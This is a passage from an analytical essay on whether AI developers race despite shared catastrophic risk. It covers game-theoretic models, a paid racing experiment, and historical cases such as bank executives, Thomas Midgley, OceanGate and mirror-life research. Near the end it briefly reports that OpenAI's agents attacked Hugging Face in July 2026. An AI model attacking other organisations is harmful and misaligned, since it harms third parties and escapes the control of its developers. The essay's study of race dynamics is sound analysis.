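Each rival wants to deploy first if leading is better than following. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out of the comparison, which leaves

*s* × *V* > *I*, or in other words *V* > *I* ÷ *s*.

The size of the catastrophe, *D*, doesn't appear in this condition, so it has no effect on when a rival deploys. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

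Suppose the investment is 1, the chance of safe success is 0.8 and each rival would lose 20 in a catastrophe. Racing starts once the prize is above 1.25. But deployment also brings a 20% chance of losing 20, an expected loss of 4, so the leader can expect to gain only if the prize is above 6.25. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". At a prize of 3, the leader can expect to lose 2.6 and the follower 4. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but they race because the leader can expect to lose less than the follower.

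The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of catastrophe. The last column counts both rivals' losses but no one else's.

| Cost of the catastrophe to each rival | Leader's expected payoff at a prize of 3 | Follower's expected payoff | Racing starts above a prize of | Worthwhile for the leader above | Worthwhile for both together above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
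| 20 | −2.6 | −4 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 11.25 |
| 200 | −38.6 | −40 | 1.25 | 51.25 | 101.25 |

A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region without making anyone more cautious. A more probable catastrophe does discourage racing somewhat, because a leader who causes one doesn't get the prize. If the chance of safe success were 0.5 instead of 0.8, rivals would start racing only at a prize of 2.

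Tan contrasts the AI race, where holding back doesn't keep anyone alive, with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back from a first strike survives as long as its enemy also holds back. Waiting therefore has a payoff of about 0 under deterrence. With the same numbers as before, a first strike would be worthwhile only if the gain were above 6.25, and this threshold rises with the destruction a war would cause.

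Jones's 0.14% limit on the risk of death that an Anthropic founder should accept for more money assumes that she would otherwise be safe. If a rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system, she faces a 20% risk whatever she does, and deploying first only adds the chance of a prize. The risk cancels out of her decision, so the limit no longer applies, however much she fears death and however patient she is.

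Tan's result also depends on the loser getting nothing, which isn't true of the AI market today, since OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions of dollars. If the follower received a quarter of the prize, racing would start at 2.5 instead of 1.25. Tan expects the first country with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human mental work, to dominate the others completely, but that is a guess about a technology nobody has built. A smaller advantage would make the race less intense.

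### Believing oneself the safer builder

So far, both rivals' systems have been equally safe. If a developer thinks her own system is safer than her rival's, the catastrophe no longer cancels out. Her gain from leading instead of following becomes

*s*(own) × *V* − *I* + *D* × (*s*(own) − *s*(rival)).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. Suppose a developer thinks her own system has an 80% chance of being safe and her rival's has a 75% chance. If the catastrophe costs 20, her premium is 5% of 20, or 1, which covers her investment, so she should deploy first even if there is no prize. If the catastrophe costs 200, she gets the same premium by thinking her system is only half a percentage point more likely to be safe. The size of the catastrophe now affects her decision, and a larger one gives her more reason to race.

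This helps explain why the people who fear AI most have founded AI companies. Tan notes that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all justified building AI partly by the danger of leaving it to someone else. They may all be sincere, but at most one of them can be the safest developer. Tan connects this to the unilateralist's curse, in which the person most likely to act is the one who has misjudged the situation. In a 2023 essay for TIME, Katja Grace similarly imagines a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob, who might sprint too.

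The premium can also be negative. If the developer thinks her rival's system has an 85% chance of being safe, she should deploy first only for a prize above 2.5. For a smaller prize, it is in her own interest to let the safer rival go first, but few developers publicly describe their rivals as safer.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that alarms everyone, wouldn't slow the race by itself. It might convince both rivals that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but each would suffer that harm whichever of them caused it, so it gives neither a reason to wait. But a developer whose own system caused the disaster might conclude that her rival's systems are safer than hers, which would give her a reason to wait.

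### Does waiting leave the risk unchanged?

The cancellation effect occurs only if a catastrophe is equally likely whether a developer deploys or waits. Tan says that a player who waits "has no impact on the likelihood of global catastrophe". But waiting could make a catastrophe less likely, because the rival might not deploy, or might deploy later with a safer system.

Suppose the developer isn't sure what her rival will do. If both wait, neither gains or loses anything. If the prize is worth 3 and a catastrophe would lose her 20, her expected loss from deploying is 2.6. Her expected loss from waiting is 4 times the chance that her rival deploys, so waiting is better if that chance is below 65%. If a catastrophe would lose her 200, waiting is better as long as that chance is below 96.5%.

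| Chance that the rival deploys if she waits | Racing starts above this prize if the catastrophe costs 20 | If it costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 1.75 | 6.25 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| 0% | 6.25 | 51.25 |

The size of the catastrophe matters in every row except the top one. If there is even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back, a larger catastrophe makes a developer much more cautious. Tan's result is correct given his assumption, but it applies only to a developer who is virtually certain that her rival won't hold back.

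Time could also make the rival's system safer. Tan assumes that the chance of safe success rises with the time spent on safety research. If four years of research had raised it to 80%, his formula implies that about 13 more months would raise it to 87%. The follower's expected loss would then be 2.6, the same as the leader's at a prize of 3. If the rival needed more than 13 extra months and spent them on safety, the developer would do better to wait. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 200, about one extra month would be enough to make waiting the better choice. Tan's comparison leaves out this extra time because he calculates both payoffs at the same moment. He accepts that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival couldn't deploy for a long time, a developer would have time to be careful. But he predicts a rush near the end, when a country that is falling behind sees that the other is about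 to succeed.

A developer's safety work can also make a rival's system less dangerous. Grace describes a game in which the rival puts all its effort into speed. Misaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of leaving the world stuck with a mediocre future. The rival is also somewhat more likely than the player to use a successful system badly. The player has a 50% chance of being first if it gives up safety, and no chance if it works only on safety. If half the benefit of the player's safety work also reaches the rival, the player should still work only on safety, because bringing the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than a chance of winning.

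This result depends on the player caring about how well the world turns out, so a developer who mainly wanted to win might still race. It also depends on how much of the safety work rivals can use. A published method for detecting deception might help every developer, but a company that keeps its method secret protects only its own systems.

### Is it really a race?

People often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes this description. So does Grace, whose 2022 essay shows how the best choice depends on the danger.

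In her examples, each of two players has 10 units of wealth, and building costs 1. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other player has. In what she calls a suicide race, building by either player destroys everything. In her third game, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, and otherwise the rules of the ordinary arms race apply. The table shows one player's expected payoff.

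| Chance that building destroys everything | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

In the first row, building is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the middle row, the best choice is to copy the rival: if the rival builds, building yields −6 rather than −10, and if it doesn't, not building yields 0 rather than −1. In the last row, building is never better. With these payoffs, the best choice is to always build if the risk is below 45%, copy the rival if it is between 45% and 90%, and never build if it is above 90%.

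Grace made up the numbers, and she notes that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of researching powerful AI. If each player would lose 100 from destruction instead of 10, a player whose rival won't build should build only if the risk is below about 8%. But a player whose rival is certain to build should still build at any risk below 90%, because the loss from destruction cancels out, as it does in Tan's model. So both are right about different situations. A larger catastrophe doesn't deter a player who is sure the rival will build, but it gives two players who expect each other to hold back a stronger reason to do so.

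AI companies behave as though they are in a race, and their executives often say that they are. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, replies that many people building AI very fast doesn't show that doing so is in their interest. She imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, so winning at chess earns them nothing. Likewise, several cities might hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and a city whose horse is full of soldiers gains nothing by being first.

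This is a good reply to anyone who treats the companies' behaviour as proof of their incentives. It helps a developer less if its rival is racing by mistake, because the rival's system would be just as dangerous. Grace accepts in her earlier essay that holding back in the hope that a rival will too doesn't necessarily make sense if the rival is known to be racing anyway. She also suggests talking to the rival, which could work if the rival is mistaken about its own interests, but wouldn't if it understands the danger and thinks the prize is worth it.

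*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing isn't in a competitor's own interest, partly because it can make a rival more likely to race. If a country thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will build AGI, and starts a crash programme that raises the chance to 100%, it has itself created the situation in which waiting is too risky. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply a similar argument to the United States and China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They judge that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, and advise the United States not to provoke a race. If they are right about China, an American government that assumes China is certain to race is making the most consequential mistake in these models.

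### When more danger slows the race

Other models place more weight on how rivals might respond to each other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that simultaneously choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating with less attention to safety. The countries are more likely to accelerate if the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks of accelerating. If the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but an agreement not to becomes more stable.

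Their basic model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, so countries can cooperate by developing it more carefully but not by agreeing to build nothing. Other papers consider stronger restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation could arise when a model of the race includes accumulating existential and systemic risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

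Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that the countries they describe are deciding whether to start a race, whereas the countries he describes are already in one and assume their rival will accelerate. But a race that has started can still stop if each side sees the other slowing down. The important difference between the two cases is what each country expects its rival to do, and those expectations can change after a race starts.

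In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the companies' top speed. While the more advanced company's capabilities are ahead of safety, a disaster could happen at any time and end both companies' profits. The companies care only about profits, so they don't have to be altruistic to slow down.

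For example, suppose that profits grow by 10% a year if both companies race. If both keep to the pace of safety research, which is half as fast, profits grow by 5% a year with no risk of disaster. At a discount rate of 12%, keeping to the slower pace forever is worth 1 ÷ (0.12 − 0.05), or about 14 times this year's profit. Racing is worth 1 ÷ (0.12 − 0.10 + *h*), where *h* is the yearly risk of disaster. That is 25 times this year's profit if the risk is 2%, but only about 8 times if it is 10%. Both companies would prefer that they both keep to the slower pace once the yearly risk is above 5%.

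A shared preference for pacing isn't enough, because each company might still gain by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria, in which neither company can gain by changing its own strategy. Simplifying their result slightly, there are three cases:

- At low risk, the companies race.
- At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so a company should race if it expects its rival to race and pace if it expects its rival to pace.
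- At high risk, only pacing is an equilibrium.

High risk can stop this race because the danger depends on the leading company. If the leader pauses, the risk falls at once and keeps falling as safety research catches up, at least until the rival overtakes. If two companies are level and one pauses, the other becomes the leader and has its own reason to slow down. In Tan's model, by contrast, the first deployment ends the game, so nobody has time to respond.

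Competition today looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model than Tan's, because developers release new AI systems every few months and can see what their rivals release, though not everything they build. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for some time, since a company could build a large lead before its rival noticed. Tan's model would fit better if one developer could secretly gain a decisive advantage.

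Hidden progress can keep companies racing even when they want to stop. In *Racing to Ruin (2026)*, companies facing a high risk of disaster relative to profits prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give up first.

None of these models shows how large the real risk is or how well developers can monitor one another. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that companies' behavior doesn't affect the pace of safety research, though in reality companies do much of that research.

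### How much does competition speed developers up?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, economist Li Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect of competition by modeling three companies from when AI automates the engineering of AI systems until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. One company wins a commercial prize, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating that rival by 2.5. A catastrophe caused by any of the three would destroy everything they all stood to gain.

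| | Share of computing spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three separate companies, with no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the one that would be best for the three companies together, ignoring harm to anyone else. By Gan's formula, each company's expected payoff under the rule is about 3.3 times what it gets from racing. They race anyway because each could gain by speeding up while the others kept to the rule.

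If one of three competing companies delayed by a month, it would lose 0.25% of its expected payoff through discounting and another 2.5% because its rivals would become more likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75%. The delay would also make a catastrophe less likely, which benefits all three companies equally, but the company counts only its own third of that benefit. It therefore accepts the delay only if the total benefit is at least three times its own loss, or about 8.3% of its expected payoff.

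Of that 8.3%, 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.5 points from the company ignoring the harm its speed does to the other two, and 7.5 points from the contest. Under a common rule, all three slow down together and none falls behind, so a benefit of 0.25% is enough.

Gan derived the 7.5 from assumptions rather than by measuring competition in the AI industry. He took the 18 months, the three companies and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 50% research share. He then set the contest's strength at the level that would lead self-interested companies to choose that share. His result therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a dangerous race if the rest of the model were right, but not whether it is actually that strong.

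Companies might instead race because they think the danger is smaller. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe, the required benefit falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, and the contest accounts for only about 1 point of that 1.7%. If the chance is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, makes the assumed 50% share an equilibrium. The median estimate in AI Impacts' survey is 10%. It should be lower than Gan's figure because it also covers futures without such a fast race, but the most dramatic results still depend on a level of danger that most researchers don't expect.

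The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest also depends on which cause Gan removes first. Racing instead of following a common rule adds 69 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If he removes the contest first, the chance falls from 75% to 12%, so the contest seems to explain 91% of the extra risk. But if he first makes each company count the harm to the others, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest then explains only 39%. The two shares average 65%, or 44% in the less dangerous version. They differ because the contest and each company's disregard for harm to the others multiply each other's effects. A company loses only 2.5% in chances of winning from a month's delay, but this becomes 7.5 points because the company ignores two-thirds of the benefit.

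In Gan's model, if only one of the three developers adopted the common rule's research share, the other two would slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if all three followed it. Contrary to Tan's assumption, waiting does reduce the danger in this model, but the cautious company would still do better by speeding up.

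The risk also rises with the number of companies. Two racing companies would take about 28 months and have a 53% chance of causing a catastrophe, while four or five would take less than 15 months and have an 81% chance. Each extra company is another rival whose prize the others can take, and leaves each one with a smaller share of the benefit from its own caution.

If each company immediately published all its discoveries about capabilities, the companies would slow to the common rule's pace without any agreement. None could then get ahead, and a company that sped up would also speed up the others. Gan calls this an ideal case. Real companies publish late and keep some research secret, and anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

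## How have people in other fields acted when they bore the risk themselves?

Economic models of a race have to rely on assumptions about how rivals respond to danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead paid people to race each other online and recorded their choices. Only the player who took a risk bore the danger, so self-interest should have encouraged more caution than in a race towards a shared catastrophe.

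### A race for £2

Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other participant. In every round, both players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

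The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 45% chance of a setback if the maximum was 90%. The loser faced no such risk and kept the small sums earned during the race.

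Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and used the choices of 338 in their main analysis. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The researchers had predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Expected points for each player if both always choose safe | If both always choose unsafe | Share of actual choices that were unsafe |
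|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56.4% |

In the 90% group, two players who always chose safe development could expect to earn almost nine times as much as two who never did. Yet players in that group chose unsafe development more than half the time, about as often as players in the 60% group. A winner who chose unsafe development at the average rate had about a 51% chance of losing everything in the 90% group, compared with 33% in the 60% group.

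The sample was too small to rule out a slight difference between the two groups. The groups also played at different times. South Africans made up 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group, and this difference could have hidden an effect of the higher risk.

The 10% group is even weaker evidence, because the researchers added it after seeing that people didn't behave as their original model predicted. Its members chose unsafe development more often, but 69% of them were South African, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. Racing was also hardly reckless with so low a maximum, since two players who both raced could expect to earn slightly more than two who both played safe.

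Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an equal chance of 2 or 70 points. People who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to choose unsafe development in the race. If the same were true of AI companies, replacing a bold chief executive with a cautious one might not slow a race much. But a coin flip for about a pound is a crude measure of someone's attitude to risk.

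### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they hadn't planned to test. The clearest was that players copied each other. If a player's opponent had chosen unsafe development in the previous round, the player's odds of choosing it were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

Copying made sense under these rules. Suppose the maximum risk is 60% and a player must make the same choice in every round. Against a rival who always plays safe, she can expect 59 points from playing safe and 49 from racing. Against a rival who always races, she can expect 5 points from playing safe and 27 from racing. Each player also does best to copy the other in Grace's game with a 50% risk of destruction.

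The evidence on falling behind is weaker, although the paper's title mentions it. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe. But among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. In a second analysis, of a type the researchers had planned in advance, the effects of copying and of race position both fell just short of statistical significance.

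Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the switch to unsafe development as fear of falling behind, but the game's rules suggest a simpler reason. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could take unsafe steps, earn more in each round, and expect no setback. In a race towards a shared catastrophe, the developer in second place would be harmed too.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition increased risk-taking. People playing alone might have chosen unsafe development just as often. Past choices also depend on earlier events in a race, and the researchers warn that the link between one player's choice and the next player's may not be causal.

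A typical winner had about £2.40 to lose. Stakes this small can show whether people notice and respond to a rival's actions, but they show much less about how someone would treat a risk of death. A player can lose £2.40 and play again, so she has no reason to be especially averse to large risks in the game, and it matters little if she chooses carelessly out of boredom. The heads of AI companies may be unusual people, but they would presumably think harder about a 51% chance of dying.

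### Bankers who kept their shares

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the heads of American banks had large personal stakes in their banks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, examined 95 banks whose chief executives' shareholdings were on record. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million, about eight times a year's pay. A fall in the share price could easily cost that executive more than a year's pay.

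Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied banks during the financial crisis and found no sign that having a larger stake in the bank made chief executives more careful. They measured each stake by how many dollars the chief executive would gain if the bank's shares rose by 1%. After allowing for differences such as the bank's size, they found that a stake one standard deviation larger was associated with a shareholder return 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. The result was less clear when they measured the stake as a percentage of the bank.

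The chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares from the end of 2006 to the end of 2008, with a median loss of $5.1 million. They could have avoided most of this by selling early, but more than three-quarters of them reported no sales. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found none who had bought financial protection against a fall in the price. They conclude that the chief executives hadn't seen the crisis coming and had taken risks that they thought would benefit shareholders.

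Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) argue in *The Wages of Failure* that bank executives' losses in 2008 should be considered alongside their earlier gains. They added up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed that year, had received from cash bonuses and share sales since 2000.

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's paper loss, from the peak share price | Over $900 million | $931 million |
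| Cash the chief executive took out, 2000 to 2008 | $377 million | $523 million |
| Cash the top five took out, 2000 to 2008 | About $1.4 billion | About $1 billion |
| Value of the top five's holdings at the start of 2000 | About $800 million | About $600 million |

Both teams made large net gains over the period, although shareholders who kept their shares throughout lost most of their money. Neither team had to return any bonuses when the profits that had justified them disappeared.

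The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives didn't expect a collapse in 2008, since they would have sold all their shares if they had. Their argument concerns the chance of a collapse at some unknown date. Suppose a riskier strategy would bring a chief executive an extra $60 million a year in cash, but add a 5% yearly chance of losing $900 million in shares. The expected loss is $45 million a year, so the strategy is worthwhile for a chief executive who cares only about average gains, even though a collapse would horrify them.

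Both papers study executives, who may have known little about the mortgages their banks were buying. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) studies people much closer to the danger, mid-level managers who bought, sold and priced securities made from bundles of mortgages. The researchers took the managers' names from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and used public records to find out what they had done with their own homes.

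Many managers bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones between 2004 and 2006. If they had known that house prices were about to crash, they could have sold up, or at least not bought more property. Their housing investments did significantly worse than those of two comparison groups, lawyers and financial analysts who didn't specialise in property. Cheng and colleagues couldn't see the managers' other investments, so some may have bet against housing elsewhere. But people rarely stretch to buy a bigger house if they think its price is about to collapse.

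This is good evidence that mistaken beliefs contributed to the crisis, but it doesn't rule out that bonuses contributed too. A trader whose income depends on rising house prices has a reason not to look for signs that they will fall. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also mention that a chief executive who stayed out of a booming market might have feared losing their job.

Anthropic's founders have cashed out a much smaller share of their wealth than the teams at Bear Stearns and Lehman had, so their fortunes depend far more on their company's future. The bankers' example suggests that this will make the founders careful only about dangers they believe in. AI compares well in this respect, because several heads of AI companies have talked about the danger for years, whereas the bankers apparently missed theirs.

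### The inventor who poisoned himself

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, almost certainly knew that leaded petrol was dangerous, because it had made him ill. In 1921 he discovered that a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault that wastes power and can damage the engine. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. By early 1923 Midgley had lead poisoning himself, and he went to Florida to recover.

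He then went back to promoting the additive. In October 1924, five workers died after exposure to it at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. At a press conference that month, Midgley rubbed the liquid on his hands, breathed its vapour for about a minute, and told reporters that he could do so every day without harm.

Midgley's poisoning gave him a reason to protect himself, but he could do that by resting, breathing clean air and leaving the manufacturing to others, without giving up the product. He could also argue that the danger came from the concentrated liquid and that drivers would be exposed to only tiny amounts of lead. General Motors had a financial reason to favour that view, because it could patent the use of tetraethyl lead, whereas alcohol, which also reduced knocking, was too well known to patent.

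Most of the harm fell on other people, and it came slowly. Car exhaust spread lead through cities for decades and damaged children's brains. Midgley died in 1944. American regulators began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars, in 2021. His case resembles the AI lawyer whose makers profit while a harm builds up across society. It is weaker evidence about a system that could kill everyone, because nobody could escape that harm by taking a few weeks off work.

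### The builder who went down with his submersible

Stockton Rush founded OceanGate, an American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. He was often aboard, so he shared the danger with his passengers. On 18 June 2023, Titan's carbon-fibre hull gave way under the pressure, killing Rush and the four other people aboard.

Rush had received plenty of warnings. David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, raised concerns about the hull in 2018, and the company fired him. Dozens of people from the submersible industry signed a letter that year urging Rush to have an independent body certify the vessel. In July 2022, the people aboard heard a loud bang at the end of a dive, and sensors on the hull gave different readings afterwards. In August 2025, the US Coast Guard reported that OceanGate hadn't properly investigated this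 and had kept using the hull. It concluded that the deaths were preventable, and that staff had feared losing their jobs if they raised safety concerns.

OceanGate charged passengers up to $250,000 each and was short of money, so independent testing would have been a painful expense. But the fares would have been worth little to Rush if he expected to die on a dive. He had told Lochridge that he had no wish to die and thought the dives were safe, and he probably believed it. His fear of death gave him a strong reason to find out whether the hull was sound, but he had already decided that it was.

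Success probably made Stockton Rush more confident. Titan had made 13 dives to the Titanic in 2021 and 2022, and everyone aboard had survived. If each dive had carried a 5% risk of disaster, the chance of surviving all 13 would still have been about 51%. Titan's carbon-fibre hull may also have weakened a little each time it came under pressure, making each dive more dangerous than the last.

LeCun's advice not to build an unsafe machine would not have helped here. Lochridge thought the danger was obvious, but only Rush had the authority to stop the dives.

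### Scientists who stopped

Some biologists have given up a dangerous project before it produced anything. Proteins, DNA and many other molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known organisms use the same form of each. Scientists had hoped to build bacteria that used the opposite forms throughout, partly to find out whether such life was possible.

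In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal Science about mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. Mirror bacteria could then spread among people, animals and plants. The scientists called for a halt to research aimed at creating them unless strong evidence showed they would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for it. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the scientists, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

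The danger was distant and uncertain. Nobody had made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least another ten years. But they gave up little by stopping. Mirror-image molecules might be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. Few laboratories were trying to build one, and none had billions of dollars of investment to repay. If the chance of a catastrophe was even 1%, an ordinary scientist could reasonably decide that the project wasn't worth it.

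Agreeing on where to stop has been harder. Scientists discussed this at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. Some steps towards a mirror cell, such as building the machinery that makes mirror-image proteins, would also be useful for medicine. Ting Zhu, a Chinese scientist who makes mirror-image molecules, has argued against stopping that kind of work. People have to give up more as the limit moves towards research they value.

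It is also hard to tell how much of the restraint came from self-interest. A mirror-life disaster could kill the scientists and their families along with everyone else, but scientists who cared only about strangers would also have had reason to stop.

### Was it fear, law or stigma?

People have held back other valuable technologies besides mirror life. Grace guesses that concerns about safety or ethics have drastically slowed the research or use of technologies such as nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and new recreational drugs. She also lists nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but adds that these may just not be very useful.

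Grace's list is good evidence that people sometimes hold back a profitable technology. In most of her examples, though, the developers neither held the technology back themselves nor were in danger from it. In her medical example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. A vaccine company's executives would have faced no danger from such a trial unless they volunteered for it.

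A scientist in China edited the genes of human embryos that became babies, and he went to prison for it. The babies bore the medical risk, but he had reason to fear the law. Human cloning is similar, though stigma also deters it. Grace notes that countries have barely pursued such reproductive technologies, even without an explicit agreement. She also complains that ethics rules may have more than doubled the work of running a survey that endangered no one.

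People's fear for their own safety did affect nuclear power and genetically modified food, but it was mostly felt by people living near nuclear plants and by shoppers, rather than by developers. It affected developers through planning objections, regulation and lost sales. These can be an effective deterrent, but only if the public has some way to refuse the technology.

Early genetic engineering is the best example of developers fearing for their own safety. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year they met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. They worried, among other things, that modified bacteria might infect people, and laboratory workers would have been the first exposed. But the biologists also cared about the public and wanted to avoid heavy-handed laws, so fear for themselves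 was at most part of the reason for the pause and precautions. They soon resumed most of the work under safety guidelines.

Biological weapons are another possible example, because a contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it. An international treaty also bans these weapons, and generals have doubted that they would work well in battle. Because countries have had several reasons not to use them, nobody can say how much the danger to the attacker discouraged their use.

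### What separated those who stopped from those who went on

The four cases differ in ways that ought to matter to a self-interested person.

| Who decided | How quickly the harm could reach them | What they believed | What they stood to gain | Competition | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank chief executives | Within a few years | Apparently didn't expect a crash | Millions of dollars, sometimes hundreds of millions | Many rival banks | Kept the risky assets and most of their own shares |
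| Thomas Midgley | Within months for him, decades for the public | Knew that lead had made him ill, but called the product safe | Career success, and patent income for his employer | Other ways to stop knocking | Recovered and went on promoting it |
| Stockton Rush | Instantly | Thought the hull was safe, despite warnings | Fares, and a reputation as an innovator | Very little | Kept diving |
| Mirror-life scientists | In ten years or more | Thought a global catastrophe was possible | The satisfaction of discovery | Few other laboratories | Called for a halt |

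Rush carried on even though he faced the fastest harm, while the mirror-life scientists stopped even though they faced the slowest. Discounting future harm would, on its own, predict the opposite.

People's beliefs about the danger and what they stood to gain explain more of their behavior. The bankers and Rush don't seem to have believed that disaster was likely, so they saw little reason to give up profits. The mirror-life scientists believed in the danger, though they were far from certain of it, and had little to give up. Midgley knew about one danger but could avoid most of it himself. None of the four cases clearly involves someone who had to decide whether to pursue a fortune despite expecting a large chance of death.

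The effect of competition is harder to judge. The bankers had the most rivals and the mirror-life scientists had few, which fits the theory that races discourage caution. But Rush took the greatest personal risk with hardly any competitors, so a person can be reckless without a rival, as the players in the experiment might have been.

Frontier AI developers, like the bankers, could gain a lot and have many rivals. As with mirror life, some of the builders also take the danger seriously. The cases don't show whether the potential gains and competition or the concern about danger would matter more when they conflict.

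These four cases also don't show how often people stop, because they weren't picked at random. They are well known because something dramatic happened in each. An engineer who quietly drops a dangerous idea leaves little for historians to find. A single case can be especially misleading, as submersibles show. Will Kohnen, who chaired an industry committee on crewed submersibles, said after the Titan disaster that ten existing vessels could dive as deep as the Titanic, and that Titan was the only one without independent certification. The builders of the other nine had let outsiders inspect their work, whether because they feared for their lives or because customers and insurers expected it.

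## What have AI companies done when their own systems proved dangerous?

Unlike the bankers and Stockton Rush, several heads of AI companies have openly warned about the danger. It was hard to tell how they would act on those warnings until July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next five months, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own work, released new models and asked for limits on the whole industry.

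### Why people who fear AI keep building it

Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, but he doesn't regard the danger as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the risk depends on how carefully developers train their systems, how well they can see what those systems are doing, and whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. He helped found Anthropic on the theory that one careful company could make the whole industry safer.

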